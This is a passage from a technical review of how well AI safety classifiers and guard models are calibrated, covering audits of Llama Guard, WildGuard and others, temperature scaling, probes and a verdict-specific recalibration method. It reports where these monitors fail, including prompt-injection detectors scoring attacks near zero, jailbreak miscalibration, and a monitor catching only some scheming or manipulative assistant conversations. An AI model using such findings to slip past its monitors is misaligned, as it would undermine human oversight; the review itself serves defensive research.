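An invariant classifier exists if the teams' differences cancel. Suppose team A finds 90% of drug prompts and 50% of weapons prompts unsafe, team B finds 50% and 90% unsafe, and the topics are equally common. A classifier that gives every prompt a probability of 0.7 is then calibrated for both teams and for any mix of them. But when team A handles 80% of the prompts, the best probabilities are 0.82 for drugs and 0.58 for weapons. Using 0.7 for both adds 0.12², or about 0.014, to the mean squared error and leaves the classifier unable to rank the two topics.

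In an example from Wu and colleagues, a numerical outcome y equals a cause x₁ plus noise, and a second feature x₂ equals y plus more noise. If both noise terms have a variance of 1, the best prediction is the average of x₁ and x₂, with a mean squared error of 0.5. Predicting with x₁ alone gives an error of 1, but that error stays the same however noisy x₂ becomes. If the variance of the noise in x₂ rises to 9, the error of the average rises to 2.5. The invariant prediction, which uses only x₁, is better once that variance exceeds 3, so whether it is the better choice depends on how large a shift one expects.

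Adding more weights can also make the condition impossible to meet. A weight equal to y counts only the cases with a positive outcome, so the condition would require all of those cases to have a score of 1. If ordinary calibration were also required, the classifier would have to predict every outcome perfectly. When groups are defined on inputs alone, the condition can always be met, because the true p(y | x) is calibrated on all of them.

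### Calibration across several training domains

Weights of this kind can come from old data with a recorded domain, such as the hospital that treated each patient. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) proposes requiring calibration in every training domain separately. If 85% of patients with a score of 0.9 are ill in one hospital and 95% in another, the classifier may be relying on a feature whose relation to illness differs between hospitals, such as the marks that technicians put on X-rays.

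A classifier that is calibrated in each of several domains is also calibrated on any mixture of them, even when the outcome depends on the domain, because its calibration error at each score is zero in every domain. An operator with a log of which team produced each past verdict could therefore check whether a classifier would stay calibrated if the teams' shares changed, although the log could not produce an invariant classifier if none exists.

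Wald and colleagues prove a theorem that covers new domains that are not mixtures of the old ones. It applies to linear classifiers with normally distributed features, some of which are unstable, meaning that their relation to the outcome varies between domains. If there are more than twice as many training domains as unstable features (at least 21 domains for ten unstable features), a classifier calibrated in every training domain must ignore the unstable features, barring coincidences, and is then calibrated in new domains too. The theorem also assumes unlimited data, no hidden variables and no direct effect of the domain on the outcome. The last assumption does not hold for the two teams. Wald and colleagues regard the theorem as motivation for their methods and not a full justification.

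Three methods were tested. The first fits an ordinary isotonic regression to all domains together. The second chooses the isotonic map that minimises the squared error in the worst domain, and the third retrains the top layers of the network with a penalty for miscalibration in each domain. The table gives accuracy in percent, starting from an ordinarily trained network, for tumour images from a new hospital, satellite images from the worst new region, and online comments across demographic groups.

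| Data | No recalibration | Pooled map | Worst-domain map | Calibration penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour images | 66.7 | 71.2 | 71.2 | 75.8 |
| Satellite images | 32.6 | 33.1 | 37.2 | 44.2 |
| Online comments | 63.7 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 80.4 |

The original network's accuracy on the tumour images had a standard deviation of 14 points over four runs, which makes the penalty's apparent benefit there less certain. On the comments, much of the gain came from a pooled map that ignored the domains. On a two-class task, an isotonic map can raise accuracy only by changing which scores fall above 0.5. Calibrating by domain added nothing on the comments when the starting network had instead been trained with invariant risk minimisation, an earlier method for learning stable features. The pooled map reached 69.0%, the worst-domain map 68.9% and the penalty 68.5%.

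On tasks with numerical outcomes, Wu and colleagues later compared the calibration penalty with their own algorithm, which estimates the weights by predicting each case's domain from its input and outcome. For incomes in new occupations, the root-mean-square error was 0.487 with ordinary training, 0.455 with the penalty and 0.428 with their algorithm. Training directly on the new occupations gave 0.332, so their algorithm removed less than half of the loss from the shift. For poverty estimated from satellite images of new countries, they measured the correlation between estimates and true values in urban and rural areas separately. The lower of the two correlations was 0.48 with ordinary training, 0.46 with the penalty and 0.50 with their algorithm. Those differences are smaller than the standard errors, which were about 0.06 to 0.09. Invariant risk minimisation did worse than ordinary training,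 at 0.38.

When domains are not recorded, one method gives more weight to cases where an earlier model had large squared errors, on the theory that such errors are more common in hidden minorities. This lowered the error in predicting ships' power consumption from 1.92 to 1.61, compared with 1.18 for a model trained on the new conditions. The method does not transfer easily to a safety classifier. Suppose a group of prompts all score 0.8, and 80% of them are in fact unsafe. Each safe prompt has a squared error of 0.64 and each unsafe one 0.04. Weighting by those errors lowers the measured unsafe rate to 20%, so a perfectly calibrated score would appear to be 60 points too high.

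These comparisons measured accuracy, prediction error or correlation in the new domains, and a model can improve on all three while its probabilities remain unreliable. *Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift* (2021) measured the ECE on pictures of objects in four styles. When the fourth style was photographs or product images, which resembled pictures the networks had already learned from, classifiers trained and calibrated on the other three styles had a slightly lower ECE than classifiers trained on one style. On art and clip art, which differed more from those pictures, classifiers trained on one style and then recalibrated did better.

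## How well calibrated are safety classifiers, and where do they fail?

Safety classifiers encounter new attacks, new languages and responses from new chatbots, and their operators often don't know which of these apply to a given text. Audits since 2024 have found that most open safety classifiers are poorly calibrated. Their calibration error varies widely with the dataset, the type of attack and the model that wrote the response. There is less evidence on whether a single calibration map fitted to pooled data could correct these errors, because few audits compare cases with the same score.

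### Reading a probability from label tokens

Most current safety classifiers are language models that read a policy and a text, then write a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe". Before writing a word, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw output, called a logit. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, take the logits z of the two label tokens, ignore all the others, and compute

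P(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / [exp(z_safe) + exp(z_unsafe)] = σ(z_unsafe − z_safe).

Logits of 6 for "unsafe" and 3 for "safe" give "unsafe" a probability of 0.95. The classifier's confidence is the probability of the label it chose, so it is never below 0.5.

A safety classifier's probability can depend on things other than the text under review. Liu and colleagues left the response blank and varied only the prompt. Llama Guard 3, a classifier from Meta, gave the blank response an average 63% chance of being safe after safe prompts and 16% after unsafe ones. A blank response can't be harmful, so the classifier was partly judging the prompt.

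Most of these audits calculate the ECE from confidence, so errors in "unsafe" verdicts can cancel opposite errors in "safe" ones, just as errors in different regimes cancel in a pooled ECE.

### Errors by dataset, attack and response model

Liu and colleagues tested nine classifiers on 12 public datasets. WildGuard had the lowest average ECE on prompts (14.4%), and MD-Judge had the lowest on responses (11.4%). Overconfidence was common, and several classifiers gave most of their verdicts a confidence above 90%.

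ECE varied widely across the datasets behind these averages. WildGuard's ECE was 6.3% on harmful requests from HarmBench and 33.8% on OpenAI's moderation data. The original Llama Guard had the opposite pattern, with 68.1% on HarmBench and 9.0% on OpenAI's data.

Some of this variation comes from the mix of classes. If every prompt in a dataset is harmful, a classifier that calls everything unsafe with certainty has an ECE of zero. A low ECE can therefore be misleading, as it was when Liu and colleagues tried a correction called contextual calibration. This method divides each label's probability by the probability that the classifier gives that label for a blank input. WildGuard gives a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the correction multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by about 200. WildGuard's ECE then fell to 0.1% on HarmBench but rose to 58.7% on OpenAI's data.

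On jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% but an expected calibration error (ECE) of 34.9%. F1 combines the fraction of unsafe prompts a classifier catches with the fraction of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. An F1 of 92.8% means at most 13.4% of the verdicts were wrong, and overconfidence cannot add more to the ECE than the error rate. If both figures describe the same verdicts, at least 21 points of the ECE must come from underconfidence. A temperature above 1, the usual remedy for overconfidence, would make that part worse.

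Liu and colleagues also grouped jailbreak responses by the chatbot that wrote them. Llama Guard 2 had an ECE of 5.8% on responses from Qwen and 39.4% on responses from Zephyr. WildGuard's ECE ranged from 9.2% on Qwen to 37.3% on Koala. Liu and colleagues dropped the smallest subsets, but some of the remaining ones may be small enough to inflate the ECE.

If a company uses one classifier for several chatbots and doesn't log which chatbot wrote each response, the chatbot is a hidden regime. Replacing one chatbot with another changes the share of responses that come from each regime.

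Fitting a temperature on one dataset did little to improve calibration on others. Liu and colleagues fitted each classifier's temperature on XSTest, a set of prompts that tests for exaggerated caution. Llama Guard's ECE fell from 20.5% to 9.4% on XSTest, but its average over the seven prompt datasets fell only from 28.5% to 26.3%, and on OpenAI's data it rose from 9.0% to 12.0%. Llama Guard 3's average stayed at 16.1%. Temperature scaling worked somewhat better on responses, although MD-Judge's average ECE rose from 11.4% to 14.5%.

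### Newer classifiers

*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 existing classifiers with its own, LLaDA-Guard. The table gives the ECE in percent for five of the 13. PHTest contains only harmless prompts that look unsafe, such as "how to kill a mosquito".

| Dataset | Llama Guard 3 | Llama Guard 4 | Qwen3Guard 8B | WildGuard | LLaDA-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat prompts | 7.7 | 11.8 | 12.0 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
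| OpenAI moderation prompts | 7.1 | 15.5 | 26.9 | 20.6 | 16.0 |
| XSTest prompts | 7.7 | 13.3 | 7.9 | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| SafeRLHF responses | 7.4 | 11.2 | 11.4 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| BeaverTails responses | 26.6 | 27.1 | 12.0 | 12.7 | 14.2 |
| XSTest responses | 2.5 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| PHTest prompts | 7.5 | 7.0 | 23.5 | 23.8 | 15.1 |
| Average | 9.5 | 12.7 | 13.8 | 10.9 | 8.8 |

Calibration has not clearly improved with newer models. Llama Guard 4 did worse than Llama Guard 3 on six of the seven datasets. On average, Qwen3Guard was the best classifier at ranking unsafe texts above safe ones, but its ECE ranged from 3% to 27%. Granite Guardian 2B, a small classifier not shown here, had the widest range, from 3% on XSTest responses to 65% on PHTest.

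LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average, though its lead over Llama Guard 3 is small and its developers ran the comparison. It estimates the text's log-likelihood under the assumption that it is unsafe and again under the assumption that it is safe, then applies σ to the difference. This assumes that half of all texts are unsafe. An operator who knew the true prevalence could apply the label-shift correction.

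A classifier's measured calibration can differ widely between two audits on the same dataset. Llama Guard 3's ECE on SafeRLHF was 25.3% in Liu and colleagues' audit and 7.4% in that of Lek and colleagues, who kept only prompts that had both a safe and an unsafe response. This selection probably explains much of the gap, though the tests may also differ in other ways.

Lek and colleagues also tested whether an unsafe prompt affects the verdict on a safe response. They paired each of 250 safe responses with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. With the unsafe prompt, the probability that the classifier assigned to the response being unsafe rose by an average of 39 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 29 for WildGuard and 10 for LLaDA-Guard. It rose by at most 2 points for two classifiers that use separate instructions for prompts and responses. For classifiers like Qwen3Guard, a wave of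 attacks would therefore raise the scores of safe responses, and a calibration map fitted before the attacks would not correct for the increase. Because the classifier also receives the prompt, a correction that used more information than the score could account for it.

*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that Llama Guard 3's scores vary between paraphrases of the same response, and that training classifiers to score paraphrases consistently also improved their calibration.

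### Forecasting how a response will end

In *ProbGuard*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) instead use a classifier to estimate, from the first few tokens of a response, the chance that the finished response will be unsafe. To estimate the true chance, they have the chatbot complete the response 16 times from the same point, label each version with a judge model, and take the fraction labelled unsafe. This gives a separate estimate of the true probability for each case, which ordinary data can't provide because they contain only one outcome per case.

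ProbGuard had an ECE of 2.5% ten tokens into Qwen3-8B's responses to prompts from PKU, a safety dataset. But its individual probabilities had a root-mean-square error of 12 points, or roughly 10 after allowing for the noise from having only 16 completions. Most of the error in individual cases therefore doesn't show up in the ECE.

Other classifiers' errors depended heavily on the chatbot. Qwen3Guard-stream, a version of Qwen3Guard that monitors responses as they are written, had an ECE on PKU prompts of 9.8% with Qwen3-8B, 18.0% with Llama 3 and 0.9% with Gemma 2. The last figure may be low only because Gemma 2 rarely went on to give unsafe answers, in which case low probabilities would nearly always be right. ProbGuard's ECE ranged from 0.7% to 9.9% across three chatbots and three sources of prompts.

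Huang and colleagues report that ProbGuard had the best calibration in all nine settings, but in one of them another method had a slightly lower ECE (9.4% against ProbGuard's 9.9%). The comparison also favours ProbGuard because its training prompts came from the same three sources as the test prompts, and most of the other classifiers were built to judge existing text.

### Why one temperature cannot remove a bias toward one class

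*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose language models and four dedicated safety classifiers on about 200 items from each of seven benchmarks, half harmful and half benign. For each general-purpose model, fitting one temperature on half of the pooled items reduced the ECE on the other half by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The table gives the ECE in percent, and the last two columns are from before temperature scaling.

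| Model | Before scaling | After scaling | Temperature | Harmful items only | Benign items only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.8 | 11.8 | 9.0 | 3.0 | 73.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 19.8 | 3.5 | 5.7 | 8.5 | 32.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.4 | 5.1 | 8.1 | 25.0 | 13.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16.9 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 7.3 | 26.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 12.5 | 3.8 | 5.9 | 8.0 | 17.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 12.5 | 4.8 | 2.7 | 31.0 | 6.3 |

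Llama-3.1-8B flagged 92% of the harmful items but also 85% of the benign ones. This bias toward flagging explains why its ECE was 3% on harmful items and 73% on benign ones. OLMo-2-7B had the opposite bias and missed 54% of the harmful items.

But even a perfectly calibrated classifier can show this split by class, so the split is not evidence of hidden regimes. Of 100 prompts that such a classifier scores at 0.8, 80 are harmful and 20 benign. It flags them all with a confidence of 0.8, so its accuracy is 100% on the harmful prompts and 0% on the benign ones. The gap between confidence and accuracy is therefore 20 points for the harmful prompts and 80 for the benign ones. Nobody knows a prompt's class when the classifier scores it, so no correction could treat the classes separately.

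The bias still matters because temperature scaling can't move a probability from one side of 0.5 to the other. Llama's temperature of 9, for example, turns 0.99 into 0.62. If only 30% of the items at some score above 0.5 are harmful, the scaled probability will be at least 20 points too high at any temperature. Platt scaling can correct this because it also adds a constant to the log-odds.

Temperature scaling worked well partly because the benchmarks were balanced. Half of the items were harmful, so 52% of the items Llama flagged were harmful, and probabilities just above 0.5 are about right for them. If scaling gave every verdict a confidence of 0.55, that would be 37 points below Llama's accuracy on harmful items and 40 points above its accuracy on benign ones, and the two errors would almost cancel. If only 5% of real traffic were harmful, about 5% of Llama's flags would be correct, and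 temperature scaling could never bring the probabilities that low.

Some of the bias comes from how the prompt is written. The models answered (A) to flag an item and (B) to pass it. When Hu swapped the letters, Llama's false-alarm rate on XSTest fell from 97% to 33%. Rewording the instructions without swapping the letters lowered it to 49%. An operator who edits the instructions may therefore need to refit the recalibration map.

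The four dedicated classifiers had ECEs of 7.6% to 17.8%, while the general-purpose models averaged 20.5% on the same benchmarks. However, the two best dedicated classifiers had trained on data that overlapped with some of the tests. Hu did not apply temperature scaling to the dedicated classifiers, so the 2.8- to 6.0-fold improvement may not extend to them.

Some newer models don't provide token probabilities, so operators have to prompt them for a stated confidence instead. For Hu's six models, stated confidence on a scale of 1 to 10 had a lower ECE than the token probabilities before scaling, but it was worse at distinguishing correct verdicts from incorrect ones.

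A biased classifier can look well calibrated when attacks are rare. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested detectors of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to a language model in a document. On 60 harmful injections and 778 harmless documents, a version of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2 had a pooled ECE of 6.2%. On the attacks alone, the ECE was 90.7%, because the detector gave nearly all of them a probability close to 0. Attacks made up 7.2% of the set, and 7.2% of 90.7% is about 6.5%, so they can account for the whole pooled error. If the set had equal numbers of attacks and harmless documents, the same scores would give an ECE of around 45%.

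### Changes in the model and unfamiliar failures

Some safety classifiers are probes, small models trained on another model's internal activations. When a company updates that model, its activations change, and the probe may stop working. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated this with a logistic regression that detected toxic comments from a language model's embeddings. They added noise to the embeddings without retraining the probe. Accuracy fell to 51.7%, about the same as guessing, while mean confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. The expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 1.2% to 22.6%, and verdicts with 90% confidence were correct 56% of the time.

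Sahoo and colleagues say that real updates may change embeddings differently from their artificial noise. They describe the drift that broke the probe as a rotation of about one degree, but this doesn't match their formula for random noise. The formula adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of 896 coordinates of an embedding of length 1. The noise has a length of about 0.02 × √896, or 0.6, which would turn the embedding by about 31 degrees. At the largest settings, the noise is at least three times as long as the embedding, so the probe's failure is unsurprising. The study shows that confidence can stay fairly high after accuracy has collapsed, but it doesn't show that ordinary updates cause such a collapse.

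A classifier may also encounter kinds of harm that were missing from its training data. This is hard to test on released classifiers, because their training data may include those harms. For *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained their own classifiers on data that excluded seven types of failure. At a threshold that flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations, one classifier caught 90.8% of familiar unsafe conversations but an average of only 38.8% of unfamiliar ones. Among the unfamiliar ones, it caught 82.7% of conversations where the assistant tried to control the user, 37.1% of those involving scheming and none of those with insecure code.

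These results concern a single threshold, but they also matter for calibration. Suppose 100 of 10,000 conversations are unsafe. If all 100 are of a familiar kind, the classifier passes about 9 of them, and about 0.1% of the conversations it passes are unsafe. If all 100 contain insecure code, it passes all of them, and the rate rises to 1%. A calibration map fitted to the familiar mix would understate this rate by a factor of about ten.

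Adding two detectors of unfamiliar text raised the average catch rate to 45.7%, but the combined system also flagged 98% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili. In a version with only one detector, adding 20 Swahili examples to the detector's training data cut these false alarms from 98.4% to 7.6%. Unfamiliarity alone is therefore a poor sign of harm, but once someone has identified the harmless group, a few examples can remove many of the false alarms.

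Training a second model to predict whether a classifier's verdict is correct doesn't solve the problem either. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tested such models on datasets outside their training data, and the best ECE was 20.6%. The models were still good at ranking verdicts by how likely the verdicts were to be correct. *UniGuard* (2026) found that confidence scores from a classifier trained without a calibration penalty were unstable across uses, such as monitoring AI agents or applying a custom policy. With the penalty, a confidence threshold chosen on development data transferred better to new uses.

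### Known datasets and hidden regimes

A difference in ECE between datasets doesn't prove that a pooled map would fail. Suppose that, in every dataset, verdicts with 99% confidence are correct 85% of the time and verdicts with 70% confidence are correct 70% of the time. A dataset with only the first kind has an ECE of 14%, and one with only the second kind has an ECE of zero. A single map would correct both. A pooled map fails only when cases with the same score have different true rates.

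Hu's results by benchmark allow a partial check. When benchmarks are the same size, the pooled ECE can be lower than the average of the separate ECEs only if some errors cancel. For five of the six general-purpose models, the two figures are within half a point, because these models were overconfident almost everywhere. For OLMo, the pooled ECE is 12.7% and the average is 17.2%. Together with OLMo's accuracy on each benchmark, these figures imply that its confidence was about 12 points too low on XSTest and 45 points too high on BeaverTails. Its fitted temperature of 2.7 lowers every confidence, so it must increase the calibration error on XSTest.

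The verdicts show a similar difference. Of the items OLMo passed as safe, 15% were harmful on XSTest and 50% on BeaverTails. Half the items in each benchmark are harmful, so prevalence can't explain the difference. A verdict is a very coarse score, and finer scores might explain part of the gap. But OLMo was more confident on BeaverTails, where it was less accurate, so a single map that preserves the order of the scores is unlikely to correct them on both benchmarks.

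Errors that depend on more than the score therefore exist in at least one model, and the results for different chatbots suggest they are more widespread. But the audits almost always compare known datasets, attacks or chatbots. They don't remove those labels and try to recover the regimes. They also don't fit a calibration map to one mix of regimes and test it on another. Hu's temperatures come from the same mix of benchmarks as the test items. Liu and colleagues' transfer from XSTest is closer to a real shift, but it changes the whole dataset, so nobody can tell how much of the change happened within regimes.

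Many of these differences are also visible in the text. BeaverTails contains pairs of prompts and responses, while XSTest contains prompts alone, so a map that used the whole input could distinguish them. It is harder when similar texts get different labels because the labelling standards differ, as with the two teams of reviewers. Each of Hu's benchmarks has its own definition of unsafe content. Hu had two language models relabel 25 items from each of six benchmarks. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.91 with each other on Aegis, but only 0.68 and 0.61 with the original labels. Aegis may have applied a different standard, although 25 items are too few to be sure. Without a record of the standard behind each label, an audit can't distinguish a disagreement between standards from an error by the classifier.

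## Does estimating reliability separately by regime help a safety classifier?

The classifier's verdict is always on record, though an auditor may not know which labelling standard or category of harm lies behind an error. Sandoval and Topcu use that verdict as the regime. Their method, Regime-Conditional Verification (RCV), estimates the chance that each verdict is right, using one small model for "safe" verdicts and another for "unsafe" ones. It reverses verdicts that are probably wrong and monitors the estimates for signs of drift. In their tests, the hidden factor is the category of harm, which changes after deployment and is never an input to RCV.

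### Calibrating each verdict separately

Recalibrating by verdict is an older idea. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, require confidence to match accuracy within each predicted class:

P(prediction is correct | confidence = q, predicted class = c) = q, for every q and c.

In one example, a classifier diagnoses half of all patients with one disease and half with another, always with 60% confidence. The first diagnosis is right 20% of the time and the second is always right. Overall accuracy is 60%, so the usual expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, but the gap between confidence and accuracy averages 40 percentage points when measured separately for each diagnosis. Every patient hears the diagnosis along with the confidence, so there is little reason to average across diagnoses.

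Gupta and Ramdas found a milder version in ResNet-50, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. When the network's confidence was between 0.5 and 0.6, it matched overall accuracy almost exactly, but accuracy was about 20% for one predicted class and about 90% for another. Across four networks, the error measured by class was often two to three times the usual ECE. Some of that increase must be noise, because each bin is split into as many as ten smaller ones. To correct the differences between classes, Gupta and Ramdas fit a separate recalibration map for each predicted class.

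With two classes, this condition is the same as ordinary calibration of the probability of "unsafe". A "safe" verdict with 90% confidence puts that probability at 0.1, and an "unsafe" verdict with 90% confidence puts it at 0.9, so the two already fall in different bins. The verdict adds information when a second model supplies the confidence, because that model can give the same number to both verdicts.

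### Probes that predict whether a verdict is right

In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained second models of this kind for language models that judge which of two responses is better. Each is a linear probe that takes the judge's activations at the last token and outputs the probability that the judge chose correctly. They trained the probes to minimise the Brier score on choices whose correctness was known.

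On JudgeBench, which was not used in training, the probe for a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge had an ECE of 7.7%, compared with 14.5% for the judge's stated confidence. On RewardBench, where the judges are right more often, the probe did worse, at 6.7% against 4.5%. The gap on RewardBench was much larger for the 8-billion-parameter Llama judge, at 14.5% against 3.8%. Radharapu and colleagues attribute this to the probes' cautious estimates, which may suit uses where overconfidence is harmful. But the estimates are still miscalibrated after a change of population, even if they err on the safer side.

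A fairly well calibrated probe can still be poor at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. On JudgeBench, the probes' AUROC ranged from 0.52 to 0.71 across seven judges, and a probe at 0.52 could rarely identify a verdict worth reversing.

Probes trained on one kind of data often fail on another. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 probes to predict the quality of language models' answers. They scored each probe on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is chance. For short answers from Llama 3.1, a probe on the middle layer scored 0.63 on familiar data, but 0.32 when trained on a single dataset from a different task. A probe on the final layer fell from 0.54 to 0.18. Llama's probability for its own answer, which requires no training, scored 0.57 in both cases.

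Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, tried to predict whether a model's verdict on a computer program was right. No predictor transferred reliably between two benchmarks. A probe restricted to the part of the hidden state that controls the verdict was the most robust predictor between programming languages for one of their two models, but had no consistent advantage for the other. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes for detecting malicious prompts were more than 98% accurate on familiar data, but that their accuracy dropped by 15 to 99 points on unfamiliar data.

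RCV's probes use the final layer, which did worse under shift in Stacey and colleagues' tests. This matters more for using RCV after drift than for its correction results, which come from random splits of each dataset.

### Reversing doubtful verdicts

Sandoval and Topcu imagine a company that has its own written safety policy but uses a classifier trained on someone else's. To represent the policy, they had GPT-5-Nano, a small language model, apply it to every prompt and response in two datasets. They call the fraction of verdicts that agree with GPT-5-Nano's labels adherence. For each new item, RCV works as follows:

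1. The classifier gives its verdict, and RCV takes the classifier's hidden state, a list of 4,096 or 5,120 numbers.
2. The probe for that verdict, a logistic regression, computes a weighted sum of those numbers.
3. A Platt scaling map for that verdict turns the sum into the probability that the verdict is right.
4. If the probability is below 0.5, RCV reverses the verdict.

A "safe" verdict is wrong only if the item violates the policy, so when RCV gives that verdict a 30% chance of being right, it gives the item a 70% chance of being a violation and blocks it. The two probes therefore amount to two new linear classifiers for the company's policy, one for items the old classifier would pass and one for items it would block.

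The table gives the results in percent, before and after correction. Beaver is a safety classifier that outputs a single score instead of writing a verdict. The third column is the share of the classifier's missed violations that RCV caught.

| Data and classifier | Adherence | Missed violations caught | Acceptable items blocked | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama Guard 3 | 86.4 → 92.6 | 70 | 4.9 → 8.0 | 89.2 → 92.2 |
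| PKU-SafeRLHF, WildGuard | 90.6 → 93.2 | 38 | 12.0 → 6.7 | 91.7 → 92.3 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Beaver | 78.7 → 92.0 | 81 | 1.8 → 8.8 | 81.3 → 91.6 |
| WildGuardMix, Llama Guard 3 | 92.3 → 94.3 | 35 | 4.1 → 2.6 | 95.0 → 94.6 |
| WildGuardMix, WildGuard | 93.2 → 94.5 | 29 | 3.8 → 2.6 | 98.7 → 95.7 |
| WildGuardMix, Beaver | 89.8 → 93.3 | 55 | 0.5 → 2.8 | 90.3 → 93.8 |

Adherence rose in all six cases. However, measuring the share of missed violations that RCV caught favors RCV, because it leaves out violations that the classifier had blocked and RCV released. The method also needed many labels, since fitting the probes and maps took 80% of each dataset, or about 13,000 items of PKU-SafeRLHF and 9,400 of WildGuardMix.

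Agreement with the datasets' human labels fell in two cases, most clearly for WildGuard on WildGuardMix. WildGuard was trained on much of that data, which probably explains its initial agreement of 98.7%. GPT-5-Nano agrees with the human labels on only 93.0% of the items, so a probe that learned its judgements perfectly would have reduced agreement even further. Sandoval and Topcu point out that correction generally moved agreement towards GPT-5-Nano's level, whether up or down. GPT-5-Nano and the human annotators are like the two teams of reviewers, and RCV learns the standard of whichever supplies its labels. The fall is a loss only if the human labels express the company's policy better than GPT-5-Nano's do.

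A narrower test shows more clearly that RCV can teach a classifier a new rule. The rule forbids agreeing to help with a harmful request, even if the response contains nothing harmful. Llama Guard 3 and Beaver had not trained on such a rule, and on PKU-SafeRLHF they caught violations of it about 12 points less often than violations of the rules they had trained on. RCV reduced that gap to at most 1.8 points. WildGuard, which had trained on a similar rule, already caught 91% of the violations and barely improved with RCV.

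### Two probes and two calibration maps

Sandoval and Topcu tested whether separating the verdicts helps by comparing RCV with a version that uses one probe and one map for both verdicts. They ran the comparison on ten random splits for each of the six pairs of classifier and dataset, and separate treatment gave higher adherence all 60 times. Because the splits reuse the same items, this is closer to six strong results than to 60 independent ones.

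They then varied the probes and the maps independently. The table gives adherence in percent.

| Data and classifier | One probe, one map | One probe, two maps | Two probes, one map | Two probes, two maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama Guard 3 | 91.5 | 91.8 | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, WildGuard | 91.2 | 91.3 | 93.1 | 93.2 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Beaver | 86.7 | 88.9 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| WildGuardMix, Llama Guard 3 | 93.5 | 93.5 | 94.3 | 94.3 |
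| WildGuardMix, WildGuard | 93.6 | 93.6 | 94.5 | 94.5 |
| WildGuardMix, Beaver | 90.3 | 91.4 | 93.3 | 93.3 |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the second probe. With two probes, adding a second map changed mean adherence by less than 0.03 points in every row, and it lowered adherence in slightly more individual runs than it raised it. With only one probe, the second map helped Beaver by 2.2 points on one dataset and 1.1 on the other.

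Sandoval and Topcu use the mixture identity to argue that one map cannot suit two verdicts with different rates of correctness at the same score. That is true, but a separate map cannot repair a score that has already lost the relevant information. With a shared probe, the estimate for verdict y has the form

σ(a_y (v · z) + b_y),

where z is the hidden state, v the probe's list of weights, and a_y and b_y the slope and intercept of the map for that verdict. The map can stretch, shift or reverse the weighted sum v · z. It cannot separate two items for which that sum is the same.

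Suppose the hidden state has two features, one for harmful instructions (harm) and one for agreeing to help (agreement). A "safe" verdict tends to be wrong when agreement is high, and an "unsafe" verdict tends to be right when harm is high. A probe shared by both verdicts might compute a score by subtracting agreement from harm. Two responses with a "safe" verdict, one with both features at 0 and one with both at 2, would then both score 0. The verdict is probably right for the first response and wrong for the second, but any map from scores to probabilities gives them the same probability. A probe fitted only to "safe" verdicts can give the harm feature no weight and so distinguish the two responses.

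The shared probe also has a problem that has little to do with regimes. Signs of harm make a "safe" verdict more likely to be wrong and an "unsafe" verdict more likely to be right, so predicting correctness requires a negative weight on the same feature for one verdict and a positive weight for the other. A single probe trained to predict whether the item violates the policy would avoid this conflict, because signs of harm point to a violation under either verdict. The 60 comparisons don't include this alternative, so they are good evidence against predicting correctness with one linear probe but weaker evidence that a company needs two probes.

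Separate treatment also raised the AUROC of small neural networks and boosted trees on PKU-SafeRLHF. These models are not limited to one weighted sum, so in principle they could learn the difference between the verdicts from the hidden state, but they evidently didn't learn it fully from this amount of data. The two linear probes had the highest AUROC for every classifier.

The ECE of the correctness estimates barely reflects these differences. It was between 1.0% and 1.8% for every arrangement in the table, including the one where Beaver's adherence was more than 5 points lower.

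### What the classifier's score leaves out

Many companies use a classifier through an API that returns only a score, so Sandoval and Topcu tested a version of RCV in which the probes take that score instead of the hidden state. This version is close to recalibrating the classifier's own probabilities under the new policy, with a separate map for each verdict.

Recalibrating the score alone gave most of the improvement for Beaver. Its adherence on PKU-SafeRLHF rose from 78.7% to 88.6%, compared with 92.0% using the hidden state. Beaver had blocked under 2% of acceptable items, so its threshold was probably too high for this policy, and moving a threshold requires only the score. Recalibrating the score barely helped the other two classifiers. Llama Guard 3 improved from 86.4% to 87.6% on PKU-SafeRLHF and stayed at 92.3% on WildGuardMix, while WildGuard didn't improve on either dataset.

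The difference is larger for missed violations. On PKU-SafeRLHF, RCV caught 70% of the violations that Llama Guard 3 had missed when RCV used the hidden state, but only 22% when it used the score. For WildGuard, the figures were 38% and 6%. Sandoval and Topcu explain that most missed violations have confident "safe" scores, like harmless items. The hidden state separates many of them from harmless items, which suggests substantial grouping loss under the company's policy. This is some of the most direct evidence that a map based only on a safety classifier's score leaves correctable errors.

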